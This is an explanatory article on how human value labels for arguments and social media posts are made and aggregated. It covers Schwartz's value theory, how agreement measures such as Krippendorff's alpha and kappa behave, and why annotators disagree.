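# The Subjectivity of Human Value Labels: Annotator Disagreement, Aggregation and the Limits of Ground Truth

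## What is a value label, and how is one made?

A value label is a statement that a text appeals to a particular human value, such as equality or personal security. Someone who argues that the state should provide public defenders because some people cannot afford a lawyer appeals to something like equality, even without using the word. The people who assign these labels are called annotators, and many are crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online and pay by the task. Computer scientists collect the labels to train programs that find values in text and to test how well those programs do it.

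*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) presented Webis-ArgValues-22, the first dataset for studying the values behind arguments. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a paper on a newer detection method, still traces the task back to that work. By June 2026, novice programmers could learn the methods from Methods Hub's *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (2026), a tutorial from the German social-science institute GESIS. In about half a working day, it teaches them to detect values in text and to evaluate the results "against a ground truth". How far the labels can be treated as ground truth depends on where they come from.

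### Why look for values in arguments

People who have the same information about a controversy often still disagree about what to do. Kiesel and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to values, because people differ over what is worth striving for and which of two good things should give way when they conflict. A later paper, *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a defence of social media which says that it might make people less polite but fosters free speech. To understand this argument, a reader has to see that it is based on the view that free speech is generally good, but agreeing with it also requires ranking free speech above politeness, which many people will not do.

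A program that could pick out such appeals would let social scientists study values in far more text than anyone can read. It could also help a writer choose arguments that suit an audience, or show two political camps which values they share. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, study posts on X with an interest in social media feeds, since a platform that can measure the values in posts can also rank posts by them. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, point out that tests of which values a language model endorses presuppose that the model can recognise values. Kiesel and colleagues list personality profiling as a possible, if less welcome, application, and they warn that someone could use value analysis to exclude people from a discussion.

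In this line of research, an argument has three parts. The conclusion is the claim at issue, the premise is a short text that gives a reason, and the stance is whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. In one argument from the 2022 dataset, the conclusion is "We should adopt an austerity regime", the premise is that austerity will help to reduce the country's deficit, and the stance is "in favor of".

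The value label belongs to the premise, which Kiesel and colleagues call "the locus of ethical reasoning". The premise usually doesn't name a value. For example, one argument says that anyone who commits a crime should face prosecution, whether or not they felt forced into it. The reader has to infer the value behind it, perhaps the wish for a safe country or a belief in proper behaviour. Annotators have to make the same inference, so labelling is interpretive from the start.

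### Schwartz's circle of values

Someone has to draw up a list of values before anyone can label a text. Kiesel and colleagues took most of theirs from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Schwartz (2022) explains in *Understanding values* that norms and attitudes, by contrast, usually concern particular actions or objects. Security and independence therefore count as values, while thirst and a fondness for blue ties do not. People also rank their values, which matters because nearly every act serves some values at the expense of others.

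Schwartz's original 1992 theory arranges ten basic values in a circle with two pairs of opposing regions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement and shares elements of both.

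Schwartz positions values according to whether a person can act on them at the same time. Defying authority can satisfy both self-direction and stimulation, so he makes these two neighbours. The same act violates conformity, so he places conformity on the far side. He adds that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

The circle's most awkward feature for labelling is its lack of natural boundaries between values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats a comparison with the circle of colours, in which each hue shades into the next. Schwartz had conceded in 1992 that the division into ten values was arbitrary and that a better one might replace it. The 2012 paper proposes 19 narrower values, splitting security, for instance, into personal and societal security. Answers from 6,059 people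 in ten countries supported the distinction between the 19 values and largely fitted the predicted order around the circle. Narrower values still have boundaries, though. Benevolence and societal concern, which is part of universalism, both express commitment to the welfare of others and differ only in whose welfare it is. An annotator choosing between them has to apply a boundary that the theory treats as a convention.

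Schwartz's questionnaires measure the values of the people who answer them. In the 2012 version, respondents read one-sentence descriptions of a person's goals and mark how much that person is like them. Kiesel and colleagues turned survey items of this sort into labels for texts, which annotators apply to texts they did not write and may not agree with.

They also added nine values, bringing the total to 54, after comparing Schwartz's values and three other lists (the Rokeach Value Survey, the Life Values Inventory and the World Values Survey) with a sample of their arguments. Each name begins with "be" or "have", as in "be creative" or "have privacy", so that it can complete the sentence "it is good to ...". The values fall into 20 categories. Nineteen correspond to Schwartz's refined values, and the twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", is new and contains "be logical" and "have an objective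 view". The level above the categories consists of the four regions of the circle, and the level above that consists of two broad contrasts, one between a personal and a social focus and the other between growth and self-protection. Annotators could report missing values and sent in 48 descriptions, such as "be fair" and "be modern", but the researchers decided that existing values or combinations of values already covered most of these.

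### From the worker's screen to the published label

The austerity argument came from an older collection of short arguments that crowdworkers had written on 71 controversial topics. Kiesel and colleagues took 5,020 arguments with good quality ratings from it and rephrased the topics as conclusions. They brought the total to 5,270 by gathering 250 more: 50 from editorials on a pan-African news platform, 100 from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and 100 from an Indian website that prepares people for group debates.

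Three crowdworkers judged each argument on MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The worker's screen had three panels. The first described someone making the argument, for example arguing in favour of an austerity regime by saying that it will help to reduce the deficit. The second showed the question "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" above a candidate answer, such as "Because it is good to have no debts", and the worker chose yes or no. The third showed the worker's progress through the 54 values, each of which had its own candidate answer. Each worker saw the values in a random order that stayed the same from one argument to the next, so that the sequence became familiar.

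To answer yes, a worker needed only to think that a speaker *might* use the value to justify the argument, and many arguments about public policy might, at a stretch, rest on the wish for a stable society. But workers were also told that one to five values are typical for an argument and that they should avoid choosing more than ten. The number of yeses an argument received therefore depended partly on how each worker balanced the permissive question against the advice to choose few values.

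Workers spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds for each of the 54 questions, including reading time. They earned an average of $8.12 an hour, or roughly 36 cents an argument, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour. Workers had to be in the United States and have at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98 percent. The researchers first limited each worker to three tasks, checked the results by hand and rejected 154 pieces of work for ignoring the instructions. They then chose 27 people to do most of the work. They collected no personal information about these people, so the age and politics of whoever judged the austerity argument are unknown. In total, the workers made about 850,000 yes-or-no judgements.

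Each argument now had three answers for every value, and the workers did not always agree. A statistical program called MACE merged the three answers into one. For the austerity argument, the merged answer was yes for "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible", and no for the other 51 values. One of those 51 was "be self-disciplined". Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, the official page of a later competition on such data, explains this value partly as exercising restraint, so a reader who thinks of austerity as restraint in spending could easily have said yes to it.

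In the last step, each argument that had received a value automatically received the category above that value in the taxonomy as well. "Have a stable society" adds "security: societal", as one would expect. "Be responsible" adds "benevolence: dependability", which concerns being a trustworthy member of one's own group. "Have no debts" adds "security: personal", which Touché describes as the belief that it is good "to have a secure immediate environment". An argument about a whole country's finances therefore receives a label for personal security because of where the value sits in the taxonomy, without any annotator having to make that judgement. Schwartz's questionnaire item about avoiding indebtedness, by contrast, describes a person who returns favours.

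### The 2023 extension

The first dataset was small for training a program, and 95 percent of its arguments came from the United States. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues built a larger version for a 2023 competition, in which 39 teams entered programs. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2024) describes this version, which has 9,324 arguments from six sources.

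| Source | Kind of text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | Short arguments by crowdworkers on 71 topics | 7,368 |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | Comments on citizens' proposals on a European Union platform | 1,098 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | Pros and cons of topics in the Indian news | 399 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | 279 |
| Zhihu | Answers on a Chinese question-and-answer site | 100 |
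| The New York Times | Editorials on the coronavirus pandemic | 80 |

The share of arguments from outside the United States rose from 5 to 20 percent, although the 50 African arguments dropped out. The researchers kept the same taxonomy, worker screening and pay, and rehired 13 of the original 27 workers. The new round added 774,360 yes-or-no answers on 4,780 arguments, and one of the researchers, an expert on values, reviewed some of the difficult cases by hand. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) goes back to the individual answers from before the merging and counts 39 annotators in all, all from Western backgrounds.

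Teams in the competition used the 20 categories rather than the 54 values. Their label file has a line for each argument and a column for each category, with a 1 where the argument draws on the category and a 0 otherwise. The argument for public defenders has a single 1, under "universalism: concern". An argument defending school prayer for students who want it and do not disrupt classes has four, under both kinds of self-direction, tradition, and "universalism: concern". A 1 looks the same whether all three workers said yes or the merging program settled a split.

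Computer scientists call this a multi-label task, because each text can have any number of labels, including none. In a single-label task, the annotator must pick exactly one. Chetvergov and colleagues used a single-label task in which annotators read a short Russian text and chose its most prominent value from Schwartz's original ten. Someone who sees both tradition and self-direction in the school-prayer argument can record both in a multi-label task, but has to drop one in a single-label task.

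In the extended dataset, 94 percent of arguments are labelled with at least two of the 54 values. Only 18 arguments have none, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues take these to involve no ethical judgement. That is plausible for some, such as a remark on how cold a vaccine has to stay in transport. But the 18 also include a passage from the Nahj al-Balagha that urges the reader to be kind to everyone, even though the taxonomy includes "be loving" and "be helpful". The absence of labels results from the same procedure as the labels themselves, and can be just as open to dispute.

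### Which value, whose value, and whether it is right

A value label records which value a text appeals to. Which values the author holds, and which values are right, are related but separate questions.

The austerity argument shows why the writer's values are separate from the label. The crowdworkers who wrote the original collection had to write one argument for a topic and one against it. Whoever defended austerity for the sake of the deficit was also told to attack it, and may have believed both arguments or neither. The annotators could not have known which, and they were asked only what an imagined speaker might give as "their justification", so a yes is compatible with whatever the writer believed.

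Researchers sometimes infer people's values from the texts they write. Epstein and colleagues describe a project in which van der Meer and others ran a value detector over 11.4 million Reddit comments and built value profiles of about 19,000 users. Such inferences also assume that people mostly argue from values they hold. That assumption is fair for someone who comments unprompted over a long period, less so for a lawyer or a paid debater, and poor for the crowdworkers, who were assigned two sides to argue.

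A value label is even less a judgement about whether the value is right or should prevail in a given case. An annotator who thinks austerity is cruel and mistaken can answer yes to "have a stable society" without contradiction. People on opposite sides can also appeal to the same value. One argument in the dataset opposes the torture of rapists because false accusations would lead to the torture of innocent people, and its labels include "have a safe country". Someone who favoured torture could claim that its purpose is to keep the country safe. Such disputes depend on how values are ranked, but a label of 1 doesn't show how much a value should count against another. Chetvergov and colleagues make the same distinctions when they test language models. They specify that their task concerns the value a situation expresses, not the model's own preference or whether the situation is morally acceptable.

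### Reference labels and ground truth

Kiesel and colleagues write that they used MACE to fuse the workers' answers into "a single ground truth". "Ground truth" is the standard machine-learning term for the correct answers used to score a program. Calling the merged answers ground truth conflates two things that can differ. A reference label is whatever remains after the merging or the expert review, and ground truth is the single correct answer that the label is supposed to record. If three other workers had judged the austerity argument, the reference label might have been different, but the fact about which values the argument appeals to, if there is one, would have stayed the same.

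In the dataset, the austerity argument has the reference label "have no debts", a value that the taxonomy lists under personal security. A careful reader could accept that the dataset contains this label and still disagree that the argument appeals to that value.

The term "reference label" comes from Chetvergov and colleagues, and their dataset shows why it is useful. Two language models first labelled a large pool of texts, and the researchers selected 1,000 on which both models had chosen the same value. Two people then labelled each text independently. For 50 of the texts, neither person chose the models' value, yet it remained the reference label in the full set. The study's rules allow this, and the researchers repeated their main analyses without those texts. But it would be odd to call the models' value the truth about what those 50 texts express.

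Some texts may also have no single correct label. Epstein and colleagues discuss a post reminding readers that not every disability is visible. Their annotators all agreed that it expresses concern for others and does not express tradition, but they split over humility. Some read the post as a call to be humble when judging other people, while others saw little humility in it. Epstein and colleagues consider both readings valid and object that earlier work on detecting Schwartz's values assumed one unambiguous label in every case. Homayounirad and colleagues also warn that a single merged label may hide disagreement worth knowing about. Disagreement alone does not prove that a text has no single correct label, since people also disagree about questions that have definite answers, and a worker with three seconds for each question will sometimes make a mistake. But merging produces a yes or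 a no for humility either way, so readers cannot tell from the final label whether it corrected a mistake or overruled a sound reading.

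## How much do annotators agree about values?

A published value label doesn't show how individual annotators voted, so researchers usually also report how far the annotators agreed before their answers were merged. The obvious measure is the percentage of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer when judging the same argument for the same value. This percentage is nearly always high for values, because most arguments appeal to only a few of them. According to the frequencies that Kiesel and colleagues published with their 2022 dataset, the average value applies to about 8 percent of the American arguments. A worker who answered no to all 54 questions without reading the arguments would therefore match about 92 percent of the final labels.

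### Krippendorff's alpha

Most researchers in this field correct for such empty agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure from content analysis, the branch of social science in which people sort texts into categories by hand. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) builds it from two quantities. Observed disagreement, D<sub>o</sub>, is the share of pairs in which two people gave different answers about the same item. Expected disagreement, D<sub>e</sub>, is the share of pairs that would differ if the answers had nothing to do with the items, as if someone had drawn two at random from a bag of all the answers.

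If D<sub>o</sub> is zero, people agree perfectly. If D<sub>o</sub> equals D<sub>e</sub>, they might as well have drawn their answers from the bag. Dividing the first quantity by the second and subtracting the result from 1 places these two cases at 1 and 0:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Suppose three people judge ten arguments for one value. One argument gets three yes votes, two get one each, and seven get none. Each argument has three pairs of people, which makes 30 pairs. The eight unanimous arguments have no differing pairs. The other two have two each, because the person who said yes differs from both colleagues. Four of the 30 pairs differ, so pairwise agreement is 87 percent and D<sub>o</sub> is 4/30, or 0.133.

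The bag holds 30 votes, 5 yes and 25 no. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is 5/30 × 25/29, and the reverse order is equally likely, so D<sub>e</sub> is 2 × 5 × 25 / (30 × 29), or 0.287. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.133/0.287 = 0.54.

A more common value might get three yes votes on four arguments, none on another four, two on one argument and one on the last. Again, four of the 30 pairs differ. But half the votes are now yes, so two votes drawn at random differ more often, and alpha is 0.74.

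| | Rare value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes out of 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Pairs that agree | 87% | 87% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.287 | 0.517 |
| Alpha | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| How often a colleague backs a yes vote | 60% | 87% |

The last row shows how often annotators agreed with a colleague's yes vote. For the rare value, the five yes votes were compared with ten answers from colleagues, and only six of those were also yes. For the common value, 26 out of 30 were.

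### Why rare values lower alpha

If a share *p* of all votes is yes, two random votes differ with a probability of about 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50 percent when half the votes are yes, about 15 percent when 8 percent are, and 2 percent when 1 percent are. As expected disagreement shrinks, the same few split votes lower alpha more. In the extreme case, only one vote in the whole dataset is yes. Observed and expected disagreement are then equal and alpha is 0, even if three workers each judged the same thousand arguments and were unanimous on 999 of them.

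Many values in the taxonomy are rare. In the American part of the 2022 dataset, 21 of the 54 values apply to fewer than 5 percent of the arguments. "Be just" applies to a quarter of them, while "be neat and tidy" applies to 0.2 percent, or about ten of the 5,020 arguments. Any alpha for neatness therefore depends on how the workers voted on very few texts.

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, complained that computational linguists had largely neglected such effects of prevalence. Correcting for these effects can hide disagreement that matters. Someone who wants to find the arguments that appeal to a rare value depends on the yes votes, and in the example above other annotators reject 40 percent of those. In most of the 87 percent of pairs that agree, both annotators say the value is absent.

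### Cohen's kappa and its relatives

Other studies report kappa, which has the same form as alpha but defines chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates how often they would agree by chance from each person's own mix of answers, while alpha pools everyone's answers.

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 arguments appeals to a particular value. The first says yes to ten, and the second says yes to the same ten and 20 more. They agree on 80 arguments, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. Kappa is slightly higher because it adjusts for the second person's greater readiness to say yes, whereas alpha pools both people's labels to estimate chance agreement. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators but also pools their labels, so in a large dataset it is almost the same as alpha.

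### What the studies found

Researchers measured agreement on moral language before anyone labelled arguments with Schwartz's values. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presented 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. The labels came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtue and vice: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. Thirteen trained undergraduates labelled the tweets, with at least three labelling each one. They could give a tweet several labels or mark it as non-moral.

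Fleiss's kappa across all the foundations ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for those about Black Lives Matter. Hoover and colleagues had expected low values because moral content was rare, and they also calculated a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence. This version ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 and was often far higher for single labels, so they called agreement on each virtue and vice "reasonably high".

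The adjusted figures deserve some suspicion. For yes-or-no answers, adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it would be 0.73 for both the rare and the common value in the worked example. In the part of the corpus on hate speech, a majority of annotators found care in 11 of nearly 5,000 tweets. Kappa for care was 0.10, and adjusted kappa was 0.97. Annotators who almost always answer no will score about 0.97 whether or not they can recognise an appeal to care.

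The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus followed in 2022, with 16,123 comments from 12 forums. At least three of five trained annotators labeled each comment. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) compared it with the Twitter corpus and a corpus of news articles in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*. They measured disagreement about each text by its entropy, which is zero when all its annotators choose the same single label and rises as their choices diverge. When they discarded the most disputed texts, a classifier's scores improved on the tweets but only slightly on the Reddit comments. But they discarded these texts before setting aside the test set, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test.

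Kiesel and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.49 across the 54 values for the arguments in the 2022 dataset. If 8 percent of the votes on a value are yes, an alpha of 0.49 means that two workers give the same answer roughly 92 percent of the time, but when one says yes, a second also says yes in only about 53 percent of cases.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.41 for the 4,780 arguments annotated for the 2023 extension. If workers again answer yes 8 percent of the time, the chance that a second worker agrees with a yes falls to about 46 percent. The new texts may have contributed to the drop. Comments from the European Union platform run to about 40 words, twice the length of the crowdworkers' arguments, and the sermons are more than a thousand years old. But roughly 3,000 of the additional arguments came from the same crowdworker collection as before, and the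 group of annotators had also changed, so the cause cannot be determined from the two alphas alone. Both were calculated from the workers' raw answers, so the extension's alpha does not reflect an expert's later review of 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed.

Comparing different kinds of labels on the same texts avoids some of these difficulties. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) used survey answers that annotators had labelled for topic, sentiment, emotion, argument and the same 54 values. The survey was about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Agreement was high on topic but relatively low on values, and also on sentiment, emotion and argument.

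In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts labelling whole interviews reached an alpha of 0.389. In a study by Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), pairs of annotators who chose one value for each of 1,000 Russian texts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58.

| Study | Text | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues | Tweet | Any of ten virtues and vices, or non-moral | Fleiss's kappa, 0.16 to 0.38 by topic |
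| Kiesel and colleagues | Short argument | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Alpha averaged over values, 0.49 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Short argument from more varied sources | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Overall alpha, 0.41 |
| *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* | Whole interview | Most prominent of 58 values, then grouped into ten | Alpha, 0.389 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Short Russian text | Exactly one of ten values | Cohen's kappa, 0.58 |

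### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The Russian annotators have the highest kappa in the last column, but their raw agreement is well below the crowdworkers', since two of them chose the same value for only 62 percent of the texts. Their kappa is higher because it corrects for chance agreement, which depends on the task. Two people choosing at random among ten fairly evenly used options would agree only about 10 percent of the time, while two people answering yes or no about a rare value would agree by chance most of the time. The last column therefore does not show that the Russian annotators did best or that experts agree less than crowdworkers.

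The number of options also changes what counts as a disagreement. If one annotator chooses "have a safe country" and another chooses "have a stable society", their labels disagree at the level of the 54 individual values. Grouping those values into the 20 broader categories removes the disagreement, because both belong to societal security, even though neither annotator's reading of the text has changed.

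Forcing annotators to choose a single value can instead lower agreement. Two people who both see tradition and self-direction in the school-prayer argument agree completely if they can record both, but they will disagree about half the time if each has to name one and has no strong preference. The experts faced a similar problem on a larger scale, because they had to decide which values stood out when someone talked at length about their hopes, anxieties and family and touched on many. With only 12 interviews, a few different choices could also have changed their alpha noticeably. An annotator reading a tweet has less to weigh up but may lack the context to tell what the writer meant.

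Researchers also select texts in ways that affect agreement. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two language models had already chosen the same value, which probably removed many ambiguous cases. Hoover and colleagues used a program to find tweets with strong moral language, because a random sample would have contained too few. Selecting tweets this way makes the labels less rare, which tends to raise kappa. Neither figure measures how well people would agree on randomly chosen texts.

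Averaging alpha across values also affects the result. If a dataset contained just the rare and the common value from the worked example, averaging their two alphas would give 0.64. Calculating a single alpha from all 60 votes would give about 0.70, because it gives annotators some credit for knowing that one value is more common than the other. An average also gives every value equal weight, so "be neat and tidy" counts as much towards the 0.49 as "be just" does.

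### Where the threshold comes from

Both 0.41 and 0.49 count as moderate agreement on a scale that medical researchers often use. Computational linguists have usually applied a stricter rule, under which 0.8 or above is good, 0.667 to 0.8 is tolerable, and anything lower is suspect. Every figure in the table is too low by this stricter rule.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta traced the rule to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis. Researchers in that field often test whether two hand-coded variables are correlated, and Krippendorff observed that such correlations tend to be statistically insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. Random coding errors can keep the test from detecting a real relationship. The lower limit of two thirds began as a cautious suggestion about when researchers might draw tentative conclusions. Neither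 number came from a study of how accurate labels must be to train a program.

In a simulation, Reidsma and Carletta created 3,000 items, each with a known correct label from a set of five, and then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders at every level of kappa from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

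When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, having ignored much of the noise even at a very low kappa. When the simulated coders instead overused one label, the network learned to do the same, so its score against the corrupted labels was misleadingly high. The agreement needed to prevent this depended on how strongly the labels were related to the network's input. Scores were inflated below a kappa of about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, and could be inflated even above 0.8 when it was weak.

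These cut-offs do not transfer to value labels because the simulation used a single simple feature. The warning about overuse still applies, since the 2022 dataset's permissive question may have led some workers to say yes too often to broad values such as "have a stable society". An alpha of 0.49 could reflect that habit or scattered slips of attention, but the two affect a program very differently. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one person's answers predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern that a program could learn. A pattern may still exist if they do not, because the test can miss it when few items have labels from both people.

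### Agreement and correctness

*Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff's guide for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes replicability from accuracy. Data are replicable if other people following the same instructions would produce the same data, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Alpha measures replicability, and researchers usually settle for it because they seldom have a trusted standard. If they had one, they would need annotators for little more than checking a sample.

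Annotators can agree on a wrong reading. Kiesel and colleagues warn that annotators from one culture may misinterpret the values implied in a text from another, and all of their annotators had a Western background. If three of them misunderstood a Chinese argument in the same way, alpha would rise. Krippendorff notes that researchers can also inflate agreement by choosing coders who know each other well, or by letting them discuss the instructions and settle doubtful cases together. Hoover and colleagues resolved some early disagreements through discussion. They then discouraged annotators from adopting rules of thumb just to match one another, fearing this would suppress real variation in moral judgement. Ten of their 13 annotators placed themselves on the liberal side of politics, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared outlook.

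Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* takes the experts' alpha of 0.389 as a sign of "inherent ambiguity" in the task. That may be right, but vague instructions or hurried reading could produce the same number. Mokhberian and colleagues illustrate the different causes with three tweets about the death of Freddie Gray and the protests that followed, all of which received widely scattered labels. One describes police beating an unarmed man and raises several moral concerns at once. Another consists of the words "no justice, no peace", and some annotators gave it labels that Mokhberian and colleagues consider unrelated. In their view, the right label for the third, which welcomes the arrest of six officers, depends on whether the annotator supports what the police did.

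A single coefficient also does not show where annotators disagree. Suppose the annotators of a post all agree that it expresses concern for others and does not express tradition, but split over whether it expresses humility. Averaging their agreement over the three values would suggest moderate uncertainty about the whole post, although they are divided about only one value. Artstein, a computational linguist who has written a guide to these measures, recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns, not just to accept or reject a set of labels.

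## Why do annotators disagree?

One argument in the 2023 dataset supports a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One worker linked this to universalism, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that the first worker may have thought that a multi-party system gives everyone an equal opportunity. The second may have thought that it solves problems more effectively and so makes citizens more secure.

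Both rationales are plausible, but the workers only answered yes or no, so other explanations are possible. Bob may have pressed the wrong key or stopped paying attention after dozens of questions. He may also not have been thinking about safety, since a yes to "have a comfortable life" also produces a label for personal security.

Homayounirad and colleagues count an argument as subjective if even one annotator gives it a different set of values from the others, so a single accidental label can make an argument count as subjective. They acknowledge that subjectivity can be confounded with annotation noise, and the votes alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

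### Label error and label variation

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what the rater thinks. Its causes include inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions. The simplest way to detect it is to give raters the same items again once they have had time to forget their answers. If two raters, Alice and Bob, disagree on political items, but Bob's second set of answers differs from his first as much as it differs from Alice's, noise could explain their disagreement without any difference in their political views.

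*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports how consistently people rated a set of pictures. Ratings by different people had a rank correlation of 0.673. When people rated the same pictures again five months later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.788. People agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with each other's, but still imperfectly, so some of the disagreement between two people would remain even if they had identical outlooks.

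Relabelling misses any mistake that a person makes consistently. Someone who misunderstands what "achievement" covers will misapply it the second time too. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore combined a second look with written reasons. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one text makes a second statement true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts and statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, shown without names, made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

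In one pair, the text says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement as false because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reasoning. Two others chose "neither" because the text gives only a lowest price, and they stood by that choice. The withdrawn label is a label error. If the annotator had defended it, the disagreement would have been label variation, which is disagreement that survives a careful second look. Two of the other annotators accepted the withdrawn explanation, so a rule based on colleagues' opinions would have kept the label.

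Annotators withdrew at least one label entirely on 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6 percent. Removing the explanations that their own authors rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. But pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8, so much of the variation remained. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the explanations that a majority of the other annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. That increase is less informative, because discarding labels that other people reject raises agreement almost automatically.

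These figures come from pairs on which earlier annotators had already split, so they do not show how common errors are in ordinary data. The annotators also read one another's explanations in the second round, so colleagues may have persuaded some of them to change their minds. Still, annotators answer a narrower question in natural language inference than in value labelling. If they can still disagree about the price of a preprint after reflection, they can surely still disagree about the benefits of a multi-party system.

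### Unstated premises, neighbouring values and "might"

The multi-party argument ends at "fresh ideas" without a reason why these are good, and Alice and Bob may have filled this gap differently. Researchers could check this by asking both workers to write down their reasons, or by having them label a version of the argument that includes the missing step. If both chose universalism once "so that every group has a say" was added, the unstated premise would explain the disagreement.

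Epstein and colleagues let raters of social media posts explain their ratings. One post warned of a solar storm approaching Earth. One rater saw concern for others in it and praised the author for sharing useful information. Another thought of the beauty of the northern lights and saw humility and an appreciation of nature. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the raters had different perspectives, but they also answered different questions, since one judged the act of posting and the other judged the event in the post. Telling raters which of the two to judge might remove some of the disagreement.

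If annotators disagree because the borders between values are blurred, they should mostly confuse neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as benevolence and universalism. Alice and Bob's disagreement doesn't fit this pattern, because universalism and achievement are in opposite regions of the circle. The Russian texts that Chetvergov and colleagues studied may fit it better. The two annotators disagreed on 376 texts, and on 339 of these one of them had chosen the same value as the language models. Chetvergov and colleagues believe that such texts have a main value and a plausible secondary one close to it. But careless answers from one annotator would produce the same count, so a better test would be to tabulate which pairs of values annotators confuse.

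Workers who agree about an argument can also differ in how remote a justification they will accept when asked "might this be their justification?" A permissive worker should then accept everything a stricter one does, and more. Homayounirad and colleagues print individual answers that fit this pattern. For an argument that entrapment makes it easier to capture criminals, two workers marked only achievement among the first 15 categories, while a third marked achievement, dominance and both kinds of conformity. In the multi-party example, neither worker's choices include all of the other's, so a difference in strictness cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing how often each worker says yes across the same arguments would show how much strictness matters in general.

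Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to break the label into smaller questions. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil et al., 2026) did this for "persuasive value", the reasons a commercial document gives for buying something. Experts kept disagreeing when they had to assign each sentence to one of three kinds of reason (performance; user experience and brand; obligation and safety) or to none. The researchers replaced the three kinds with nine yes-or-no criteria and had five language models apply each criterion to 4,699 sentences.

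Some criteria were much harder to apply than others. All five models found "perceived quality" in 45 percent of the sentences where at least one did, compared with only 20 percent for "mandatory requirement". Rair and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the wording, which doesn't make clear whether a requirement has to be legal, contractual or operational. In addition, 45 percent of the sentences that met any criterion met criteria for more than one kind of reason. Having to pick a single kind for such a sentence causes disagreement even if the criteria are clearly worded, as it would with the school-prayer argument.

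The 45 percent is probably too high, since a yes from one of the five models was enough to count. But when five human experts labelled a sample, they disagreed most often about the boundary between performance and user experience, where the models also found the most overlap. With similar criteria for values, annotators could say whether an argument names equality, needs it to persuade, or is merely compatible with it. Alice and Bob's answers would then show whether they disagree about the argument or about the word "might".

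### What 1,079 Americans saw in posts

Epstein and colleagues ran the largest study of disagreement about Schwartz's values in text. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and used the language model GPT-4o to remove incomprehensible posts and find more examples of rare values. Another 1,079 Americans, roughly balanced by party and sex, each rated 30 randomly chosen posts, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 refined values. In total they rated 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

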